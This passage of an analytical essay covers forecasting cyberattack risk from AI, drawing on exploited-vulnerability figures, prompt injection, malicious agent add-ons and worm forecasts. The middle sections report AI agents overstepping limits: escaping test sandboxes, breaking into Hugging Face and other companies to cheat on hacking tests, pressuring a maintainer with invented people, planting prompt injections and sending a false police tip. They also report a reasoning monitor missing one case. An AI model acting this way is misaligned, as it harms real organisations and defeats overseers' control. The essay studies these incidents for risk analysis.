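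The clearest successes were the 35 times attackers gained control of a decoy server run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had deliberately made the attack easy by using a single worker process. With many workers, an attacker's successive requests may go to different processes, which presumably makes it harder to corrupt the right piece of memory.

But better exploits were possible. Deniz reports that a researcher took about 19 hours to break into a server baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin, and then published the method. The security company Trail of Bits built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on busy servers with ordinary settings, but the company had not released the code. So the lack of victims by 26 October didn't mean the flaws were harmless on normal websites.

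Days later, on 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations and that both flaws were now on the CISA KEV list. The security company Dream had also uncovered a campaign by a suspected Chinese group. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the group's exploit as AI-assisted and says that it gave the attackers full control of 25 servers. According to *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026), the servers were firewalls, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

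This attack took much more work than sending the same request to thousands of websites. Dream told Greig that PHP2Shell let the group run commands on the firewalls but didn't give it full control, so the group combined it with a flaw in Linux. The group had also adapted its PHP2Shell code to one vendor's firewall, with separate settings for different versions. Fixes for the big hosting companies would not have protected these firewalls, and the owners may not have known that the devices contained PHP.

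PHP2Shell is therefore a case where AI did lead to exploitation. Bugs that nobody could use in 2024 became two exploited flaws in 2026. Adding them to VulnCheck's July figures would give 16 exploited flaws out of 1,063, raising the share from 1.3% to 1.5%. The increase is small, even though the flaws affected software on most of the world's websites, because a flaw in PHP counts the same as one in a program with a hundred users.

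The case also shows that a judgement that a bug is unexploitable can quickly go out of date. Many other projects must have old bug reports that developers set aside for the same reason, and an AI system can go back through them with little effort.

Whittaker says the expected wave of hacked websites didn't come because the fixes reached the biggest hosts in time and the flaws were hard to exploit. If most sites were safe mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit, better AI will weaken that protection. If the early fixes protected more of them, the outcome depends on defenders finding such flaws first and keeping them secret for months, but even this time at least one attacker seems to have known in advance.

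These flaws also remain dangerous because many servers run outdated versions of PHP. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code, this time by interrupting PHP while it overwrites a user's stored session data. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation told Reuters that it was receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stayed about the same. It would struggle to organise months of secret preparation for every serious flaw that AI finds.

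## Do the same base rates apply to AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction at each step. Criminals can attack agents as they can any other software, and they have much more to gain from an agent than from an industrial controller. Agents can also be the attackers. In 2026, several agents broke into real companies' systems, although nobody had told them to attack those companies and nobody stood to make money from it.

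### Attacks on AI products

Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly classed as exploited in the first half of 2026, 28 were in AI products, such as tools for building models, gateways to AI services, and agents. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 (36%), compared with 51 of the other 467 (11%). The difference may be because opportunistic attackers are especially interested in AI products, but it may also be because VulnCheck chose to run a lot of AI software on its decoys.

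We can't calculate an exploitation rate from the 28 exploited flaws in AI products, because Garrity doesn't report how many flaws in AI products became public in the same period. The rate would match the overall 1.4% if the total were 2,000, but would be four times as high if it were 500.

The attacks on the AI tool LangFlow show that attackers want such products for more than mining cryptocurrency. They also stole login details, probably for paid AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and tried to move on to other machines on the same network.

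OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in January 2026, runs on the user's own computer with access to files, passwords and connected services. By the end of March, about 500,000 copies were exposed to the public internet, nearly four times the number of industrial hosts that Censys counted worldwide. Employees had installed most of them without their IT departments knowing. This account comes from Sivesind (2026), *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, which uses figures from ThreatDown, a security vendor.

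Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons, called skills, from a public marketplace. Malicious skills appeared within days of the marketplace's launch, and within a month a researcher had found more than 1,000, including the site's most downloaded skill. Some stole passwords while otherwise working as advertised.

A malicious skill can work without a CVE, because the user installs it. The share of OpenClaw's CVEs that attackers exploit would therefore exclude these attacks, just as the share for PLCs excluded attacks through the manufacturers' own software. We also can't calculate a rate per agent, because we don't know how many users lost anything. But criminals began attacking OpenClaw in large numbers within weeks, whereas they ignored most exposed PLCs for years.

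### Prompt injection in tests and in the wild

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The system may follow them as if they came from its user. This is hard to prevent completely because agents are built to read text and act on it.

A prompt injection test measures how often an agent obeys malicious text that it reads, so its success rate is more like a CVSS score than an EPSS score. The rate in the wild also depends on how often attackers plant such text where the agent will find it. Suppose an injection works 10% of the time in tests, and one in a million pages contains one. An agent that reads 10,000 pages a year would have about a 0.1% chance of falling for an injection that year. If attackers planted 100 times as many injections, the chance would rise to almost 10%, with no change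 in the test result.

Some attempts in the wild are known, but they aren't enough to calculate a rate. ThreatDown found skills that altered the files an agent uses as its memory, to make the attacker's influence last. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security told Sivesind that about two-thirds of AI-related incidents still come from traditional weaknesses, and the rest from prompt injection and several other problems specific to AI. Barr gave no source for the estimate, but it fits VulnCheck's evidence that attackers often get into AI products through ordinary software flaws.

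### What agents offer an attacker

Industrial devices were protected from large-scale crime because they lacked certain features, most of which agents have. Agents are numerous and much more alike than industrial controllers. All copies of OpenClaw run the same basic software and can use the same marketplace. Agents from many companies also rely on the same few AI models, so one trick may work on a great many agents.

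Access to an agent is also valuable because the agent often holds the passwords it needs for its work. And attackers can test their methods much more cheaply on an agent than on a PLC, because anyone can install an open-source agent at home and attack it as often as they like.

Defenders have one advantage, which is that a company running an AI model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas owners of controllers rarely install updates. This could shorten how long an attack on the model itself keeps working, but it does little to protect software that employees installed without telling anyone.

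The record of industrial controllers is therefore a poor guide to how often criminals will attack agents. Popular website software such as WordPress plugins is a better reference class because, like agents, it is widespread, easy to test and often exposed. Even if attackers use only a small share of the flaws in AI products, they may attack agents often.

### Break-ins that no human directed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that broke out of the company's training runs and tests. OpenAI had not given them internet access, but they got around the restrictions. In June they gained administrator access to an internal service that supplied software packages. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while running under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

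The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI, though no OpenAI customer data was affected.

They did this to cheat on a hacking test. Most already had the correct answer, but some had read online that the test also checked how they found it, and they told the others. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the days they spent breaking into another company's systems did not raise their scores.

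Agents also influenced one another through messages on the internal service. One paused because its planned action would be unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". That resembles a successful prompt injection, except that the misleading text came from an agent with a similar aim. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test on seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,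 and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents also tried to plant prompt injections for other AI systems to read.

Anthropic had meanwhile searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The tests ran without the usual misuse filters. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

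These incidents caused real harm. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the test's fictional target, took passwords and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

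At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that everything they reached was part of a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded in September that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified carrying on. It also reported a fourth incident, from January. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the AISI case. In simulated replays, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models, so better-labelled tests alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

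Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder incidents that were not limited to hacking tests. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

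### Why the profit condition doesn't restrain an agent

The need for profit, which limits criminals' attacks, did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents weren't trying to make money. They also had no reason to fear arrest, and the company running them paid for the computing.

Agents can also tolerate far more failed attempts than people can. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda notes that the record of the Hugging Face attack contains about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. A human attacker would probably have moved on to an easier target long before that.

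An agent's targets may therefore have little in common with a criminal's, and being worthless to criminals gives a system little protection if an agent finds a use for it. Agents attacked Hugging Face because it might have held test answers, and another company because of its name. OpenAI's agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so a forecast based on its history would have predicted about two edits a year.

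However, an agent has no reason to touch a system unrelated to its task. An agent looking for the answers to a test, for example, would gain nothing from breaking into most pumping stations. Agents may attack far fewer systems than criminals with the same abilities would, but it will be harder to predict which ones.

Agents can also change which targets human attackers choose. Sivesind describes an attacker with no background in industrial systems who broke into several Mexican government organisations in early 2026. Claude identified the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it, although the attacker hadn't asked about it. The attempt failed, but many industrial systems have been safe partly because few criminals knew how to find them or what to do with them.

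lucavauda concludes that historical base rates describe a world that no longer exists. That is too strong for attacks by people, since the number of flaws they are known to exploit had grown only slowly by mid-2026. It is more convincing for agents acting on their own, because the old rates come from people who had to consider money, effort and punishment.

Training, safeguards and limits on the systems it can reach restrain an AI agent. These restraints depend on whoever runs the agent, and they can be removed. ThreatDown found more than 6,600 models on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of safety restrictions.

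### Evidence mostly from tests

The serious incidents all happened under unusual conditions. Researchers had asked the agents to hack something, weakened their safeguards and sometimes given them tasks that were close to impossible. During the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of AISI's tasks were misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to break the rules to succeed, though agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed.

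Safeguards seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

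These are good reasons not to apply the rates from tests to ordinary use, but ordinary runs far outnumber hacking tests. If there were 10,000 ordinary runs for every test and their incident rate were 100 times lower, they would still produce 100 times as many incidents. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower than that, since most users don't ask for anything like hacking, but the October cases show that agents sometimes exceed their permissions in other work too.

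### The missing denominator

We can calculate a rate from each of the published reviews, but the results differ by a factor of about 14 million.

| Runs reviewed | Number of runs | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 43 | 9 | about 1 in 5 |
| All seven models in AISI's test | 122 | 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | about 1 in 23,500 |
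| Anthropic's wider search | about 481 million | 7 | about 1 in 69 million |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the top row, which gives the rate for one model in one test where it had every opportunity to misbehave. The 43 runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If they had been independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%.

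The bottom row has the opposite problem. Anthropic searched a deliberately broad set of records, including many tests unrelated to hacking. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review. An agent that can't reach anyone else's systems can't break into them, so counting its runs lowers the rate without showing that agents behave well.

Even the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review varied in model, date and setup. BTW Media argues that this number is the scope of a review and shouldn't be used as the denominator of a failure rate. The review also missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one in the fourth incident. AISI and Anthropic also counted different things, since AISI included unsuccessful actions against real people, while Anthropic's seven runs all involved unauthorised access.

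Few figures are available on how often AI agents misbehave during ordinary work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises one exception, Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its individual responses and transferred data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. A long task can involve a hundred responses. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, about 1% of such tasks would include at least one case, so the behaviour would look about a hundred times more common when counted by task than by response.

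For a forecast of break-ins by agents, the most useful denominator would be the number of runs in ordinary use in which an agent could reach systems it had no permission to enter. Companies would need to report it separately for each model and set of safeguards, along with how many runs they monitored. We could then estimate:

incidents per year = runs per year × share of runs with such access × chance of a break-in in each of those runs

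It would also help to know how often the agent couldn't complete its task within the rules, since that seems to make break-ins more likely.

A large number of runs could still give false confidence. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as when Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. A million runs of one model without an incident may therefore provide little evidence about its successor, or about the same model with different tools. Some incidents will also be missing from the count. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

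Companies have much of the data they would need, but no US law requires them to disclose such incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. The EU's AI Act may require them to disclose serious ones. OpenAI, which had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode before outside researchers did, promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Incident reports alone would only add to lists such as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Companies would also have to publish how many comparable runs ended without an incident before anyone could calculate a rate.

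## How should a forecaster use these base rates?

Nobody has published the counts needed to forecast break-ins by AI agents in ordinary use, so those forecasts still rest mostly on judgement. Forecasts of attacks by people who use AI as a tool can start from a long record of past attacks, but the forecaster has to choose the right part of that record and adjust for what AI has changed.

### From a question to a number

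A forecast needs to name an event that someone can check later, because a claim like "AI will make water systems less safe" is too vague to score. One checkable forecast, with a date, a threshold and a source, is "Before the end of 2027, CISA will confirm that attackers interrupted the supply at ten or more American water utilities in one month." People would notice those interruptions, whereas a forecast of quiet intrusions would need a correction for undetected ones.

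The next choice is the unit, which can be a flaw, a device-year or a country-year, depending on who needs the forecast. For AI forecasts, the most useful rate is often campaigns per attacker-year, meaning how often one capable group launches a campaign in a year. A rate per device-year depends on how many attackers there were when it was measured, and a forecaster who doesn't know that number can't adjust the rate for a new one. Suppose five groups can attack a type of controller, each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, and a campaign hits 15% of the devices. The yearly risk to each device is about 5 × 2% × 15%, or 1.5%. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 25, the risk rises to about 7%.

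The choice of reference class can matter more than any later step. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists 17 major attacks between 1998 and 2023 by worms, which are malware that copies itself from one computer to the next. Thirteen of them came between 1999 and 2004, a rate of more than two a year. Only two came after 2008, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. A forecaster who starts counting in 2009 therefore gets about one major attack every eight years, while one who uses 1999 to 2004 gets a rate more than 15 times as high.

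Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security. For example, a 2004 change to Windows XP's default settings raised the share of users with current software from 5% to 90%. If AI made worms as easy to write as they were in 2003, the older rate would be the better guide. When the choice of reference class isn't obvious, it's best to calculate the rate for several classes and give the range.

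Only then is it worth breaking the risk into factors:

expected damage per year = capable actors × share willing × attempts per willing actor × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first attempts to fill in a formula like this. Murray's team modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They first used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. Then they estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular hacking tasks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the same order as a general method. The order matters because a claim like "AI triples the risk" means little unless we know the risk without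 AI.

For one of the nine, ransomware against small companies, they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't go above 1. One expert estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its baseline without AI, perhaps because the expert overlooked the baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats it as an open question whether even superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, can usefully estimate how much an AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

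### Which factors AI changes

AI directly changes the number of capable actors, the number of attempts each makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and these changes multiply. If AI doubled the number of capable actors, tripled the attempts each made and raised their success rate by half, successful attacks would increase ninefold. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that explained most of the increase across their models, so a forecaster who adjusts only the success rate will probably miss much of the effect. They also warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

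AI has less direct influence on whether a person wants to attack, but it can change who is able to. If the people who gain the ability are more willing to attack than those who already had it, the average willingness of capable actors rises even though nobody has changed their mind. The exception is AI agents that attack without being told to, since no human has to want the attack. AI can increase the damage from some attacks by finding valuable files, but it has little effect on whether the staff of a water plant can run the pumps by hand.

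AI also helps defenders, which can lower attackers' chance of success. Halstead and Righetti expect it to help both sides find flaws faster, attackers write exploits faster, and defenders write fixes faster. It helps less with getting owners to install the fixes. They therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk of worms for the first two weeks to three months after its release, and the effect after that is unclear. An annual average could hide a short period of much higher risk.

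A base rate for all attacks on a type of target is a useful check on even a careful list of factors, because it includes routes that the forecaster didn't think of. Murray and colleagues excluded hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. Both of their infrastructure scenarios involve a state-level group that breaks into an office network and works its way to the industrial equipment. In the PLC attacks of 2026, the attackers connected straight to exposed controllers. Whoever they were, much less skilled people could have used the simpler of their methods.

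### Three calculations

Suppose 1,000 utilities each have a 0.1% chance of being attacked in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If a single group decides whether to attack all of them at once, the chance is 0.1%. The expected number of victims is one a year in both cases, but in the second case all 1,000 are attacked together, on average once in a thousand years.

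The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 1 in 22,000 if the attacks were independent, but 99% if they all depended on one decision. After ten years without an attack, the forecaster should therefore conclude either that the risk is far below 0.1% per utility or that the attacks, if they come, will come together, but can't tell from those years alone which is true.

In the second calculation, attackers exploit a smaller share of published flaws but a larger number of them. If attackers exploit 2% of 40,000 flaws, they exploit 800. If the share then falls by a quarter, to 1.5%, while the number of published flaws grows by half, to 60,000, they exploit 900. With that much growth, the share would have to fall by more than a third for attackers to exploit fewer flaws than before. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are close to this example.

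The third calculation is for an event that hasn't happened. Zero attacks in ten years doesn't mean that the rate is zero, and the rule of three gives only an upper bound. To get a best estimate, a forecaster can describe the uncertainty about the rate with a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters. One, the shape, goes up by one for each event, and the other goes up by one for each year of observation. A common starting point for someone who knows very little is a shape of 0.5 and zero years. After ten years without an event:

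average rate = (0.5 + 0) / (0 + 10) = 0.05 events a year

The chance of at least one event in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. If AI makes five times as many actors capable, and the new ones are as willing as the old, the rate rises to 0.25 a year and the chance to 22%. Averaging over all the rates the distribution allows, instead of using only the average rate, lowers that chance to about 18%.

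The assumption about willingness can change the forecast by much more than the difference between 18% and 22%. If the newly capable actors are a fifth as willing as the old ones, the rate is 0.05 × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or 0.09, and the chance is 9%. If they are three times as willing, the rate is 0.65 and the chance is 48%.

The starting point also matters, because ten years without an event contain little information. With a shape of 1 instead of 0.5, the estimates double to 0.1 events a year without AI and 0.5 with it, and the chance with AI becomes 39%. A single event would also change the estimates substantially. If the first attack came in the eleventh year, the estimate without AI, using a shape of 0.5, would rise from 0.05 to 1.5 / 11, or 0.14.

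### The GovAI forecast of AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti had almost as little historical data when they forecast how much AI could increase the damage from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

They think the main obstacle to another such worm is obtaining what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit needs no action from the victim, gives the attacker at least administrator control of the machine, and works on more than ten million systems. The best evidence for this is a kind of natural experiment. EternalBlue leaked in April 2017, and both worms used it within two months.

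They then imagined a study showing that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, write an elite exploit in three months. They assumed anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. To estimate the risk with and without the model, they divided attackers into five classes. For each class, they multiplied the probability that its members can build a worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to release it in a given year. They combined the five results into the chance of at least one attack, assuming the classes acted independently.

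Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The table shows the median estimates assuming no further progress in AI. The second column gives Halstead and Righetti's own figures.

| Class of attacker | Can write an elite exploit | At least one is willing (Halstead and Righetti) | At least one is willing (experts) | At least one is willing (superforecasters) |
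|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 33% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 95% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to make one, so AI could raise the risk sharply by making it easier for them to build one, even if no one's motives change.

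The three groups disagree widely about the capable attackers. If we combine each group's medians in the same way, including its estimates of who can do the rest of the work on a worm, the yearly chance of an attack is about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. These figures are rough because multiplying medians doesn't give the group's median answer, and only four experts answered these questions.

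We can check these estimates against the record, which contains no comparable worm from 2018 to 2025. If the yearly chance were 4%, the probability of eight years without one would be about 71%. It would be 9% at a yearly chance of 26%, and 2% at 38%. Unless attackers have recently become more willing or more capable, the lower estimates fit the record better.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Assuming AI made elite exploits widely available, the median expert put the chance at 41%, or 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%, or three times the baseline. Under that assumption, the experts' expected damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

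Halstead and Righetti reject the two baselines as implausible, because past worms did only about $1 billion of damage a year. A forecaster could apply the survey's multiplier to that historical level, which would give roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model has a similar range, with AI adding roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. But respondents who were wrong about the baseline by a factor of ten may be wrong about the multiplier too.

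The historical rate is also uncertain. Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 and estimate a yearly chance of about 13%. But both worms came from one leak, so they are closer to one event than two, and the rate could be about 6%.

The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and it took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. The report puts the median expert's date for AI that meets the condition at 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' date two years earlier in each case. In early 2026, Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecast dates conservative and find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their condition.

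They also left out worms that change their own code as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of threat. Scientific American reports that the paper's prototype, which ran only in an isolated virtual environment, doesn't depend on a single weakness, so variety among targets may offer less protection than it used to.

Other forecasts rely on direct judgement alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 areas of AI risk. They gave 18 of these areas at least a 10% chance, within five years, of catastrophic harm such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. If the 18 areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. Anyone who finds that too high has to lower the separate estimates or assume that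 many of the catastrophes would share a cause.

The record of cyberattacks can't rule out a figure like 10%. If no cyberattack did $100 billion of damage in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, the Gamma calculation gives about a 14% chance of one in the next five years. But the 14% is hardly evidence for the experts' view, because almost all of it comes from the calculation's starting assumption.

### Lack of motive or lack of effort?

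How much a forecaster should raise an old base rate depends on why it was low. Making attacks easier could change the rate a great deal if the effort had put attackers off, but it will change little if they never had a reason to attack.

Biological attacks are a useful comparison because they are rare. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with people who have decades of laboratory experience. They say bioweapons are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a disease spreads, and a government that vaccinates its own people first may give away its plan. People who want to cause harm tend to choose the tool most likely to achieve their goal, and for almost any goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes some of the work on a bioweapon easier, but it makes the alternatives easier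 too, so Olvera thinks it hasn't yet changed the choice much.

This is a good argument against assuming that people will carry out every attack that AI makes possible. But if cyberattacks are among the cheaper alternatives, it's also a reason to expect more of them. The number of attacks can also rise even if the ranking of weapons stays the same. If every option costs a tenth as much, people who couldn't afford any of them before may now attack with the cheapest.

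Olvera also describes changes that could make bioweapons more attractive or easier to produce. Economic upheaval could leave more people wanting to do harm, and automated laboratories could reduce the skill required. So even on Olvera's account, the low rate depends on conditions that could change.

The risk researcher David Manheim is much less reassured by the rarity of past attacks. Manheim argues that email servers, toy drones and internet-connected alarm clocks are insecure because people have rarely tried to attack them, so their owners have become complacent. Owners can get away with this only while hacking takes effort and there are richer or easier targets elsewhere. With AI, an attacker could try so many targets that even if only a few per cent of the attacks succeeded, they would overwhelm the people who respond to them. Manheim adds that even if AI eventually favours defenders,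 that won't help in the short term.

The history of worms supports Manheim. Halstead and Righetti estimate that up to a quarter of the major worms were meant to cause widespread destruction and about 12% to show off hacking skill. Low-skilled people stopped releasing major worms after security improved, and there is no sign that they lost interest. The quiet years that followed are therefore poor evidence that people lacked a motive.

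But the same history shows that some attackers hold back even when they have the means. The criminals behind the Conficker worm infected about ten million computers in 2008, then never used them for a major attack because the worm had attracted too much attention. The number of exploited flaws also grew slowly up to mid-2026, which suggests that effort was not the only thing holding attackers back, although it may be too early to tell.

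Whether motive or effort is the main limit on attacks probably differs by target. Attackers have little to gain from hacking a toy drone, while a small company with money and poor security may have been protected mainly by the shortage of attackers. A forecaster who is unsure can average the two views, weighted by confidence in each. Suppose AI would multiply the attack rate by 1.2 if motive is the main limit and by 10 if effort is. With equal confidence in each, the expected multiplier is 5.6. Even with only 10% confidence that effort is the main limit, the expected number of attacks roughly doubles.

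### Scoring a prediction from 2020

In 2020, Dodson and colleagues predicted that criminals would become more interested in industrial devices as those devices became more like consumer ones. They expected factories to connect many more sensors, and companies such as Microsoft and Huawei to sell common platforms with more computing power and cheap development kits. All 14 conditions that they said enable large-scale attacks would then be at least partly met. Criminals might move to industrial devices if they faced more competition or better security in consumer ones, and malware written for consumer devices might also infect industrial ones.

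The prediction that interest would grow was right, but the known attacks of 2026 don't fit the rest of the forecast. The spring campaign, which US agencies linked to Iran, had no obvious way to make money, and the MicroLogix controllers attacked in July were the kind of old, specialised equipment that was expected to be unattractive.

This is only a partial score. The prediction had no deadline or threshold, so it could still come true. Criminal interest may also have grown in ways that these attacks don't show. Checking would require repeating the search of criminal forums, the decoy study and the search for infected devices. Some weak evidence suggests that criminal interest hasn't grown much. When Murray and colleagues chose realistic scenarios in 2025, they assigned ransomware to criminals but sabotage of industrial systems only to state-level groups.

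A forecast's score depends heavily on how we word the event. "By the end of 2026, criminals will have attacked 1,000 exposed controllers for profit" would be false on the public evidence. "By the end of 2026, attackers of any kind will have targeted 100 water systems in one country in one month" would be true. The list of enablers could have supported the second forecast, because it included ideological motives, and Dodson and colleagues mention conflict between states as a possible incentive, but they applied the list mainly to cybercrime. It's safer to leave the attacker's identity out of the event unless it matters for the decision.

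### Signs that an old base rate is expiring

A base rate is useful only while the conditions behind it last. Several of those conditions are visible from outside.

| Sign | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a packaged tool | Many more people can attack | EternalBlue leaked a month before WannaCry |
| Many targets start to use the same software | One exploit reaches more victims | Hundreds of industrial device types support CODESYS |
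| A new way to profit appears | Criminals are more willing | Victims can pay ransoms in Bitcoin |
| Conflict between states begins or escalates | Governments are more willing | The PLC attacks escalated during hostilities with Iran |
| Powerful exploits become cheaper | More people can write them | A price collapse would suggest that lone hackers can |
| Attackers start to discuss or test a neglected target | Interest is growing | Forum posts about Monero rose along with mining malware |

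The price of exploits is especially useful because it reflects what attackers can do in practice, rather than what an AI model achieves in a test. Brokers pay about $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti point out that there are tens of thousands of professional hackers, so if individual hackers could write such exploits, supply would be large and prices would quickly collapse. One broker's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, which suggests elite exploits were still scarce, although demand may also have grown.

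Another of their indicators points the other way. In a preliminary analysis done with an AI model, they found about four elite exploits used in real attacks from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. These numbers are small, and the increase could reflect better detection. The exploits they could trace came from the United States and its allies, from companies that sell surveillance tools, and from one prize-winning researcher, rather than from ordinary criminals.

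It helps to decide in advance how much each sign would change the forecast, since it's easy to explain one away after it appears. A forecaster might plan to double the estimated number of capable actors if someone publishes a working tool, and to switch to the rate from past conflicts if a new one begins. Some signs will be false alarms, and others will come too late for many owners. WannaCry struck about a month after the exploit it used was leaked, and a utility that needs a year to replace its controllers would have to start before any of these signs appeared.
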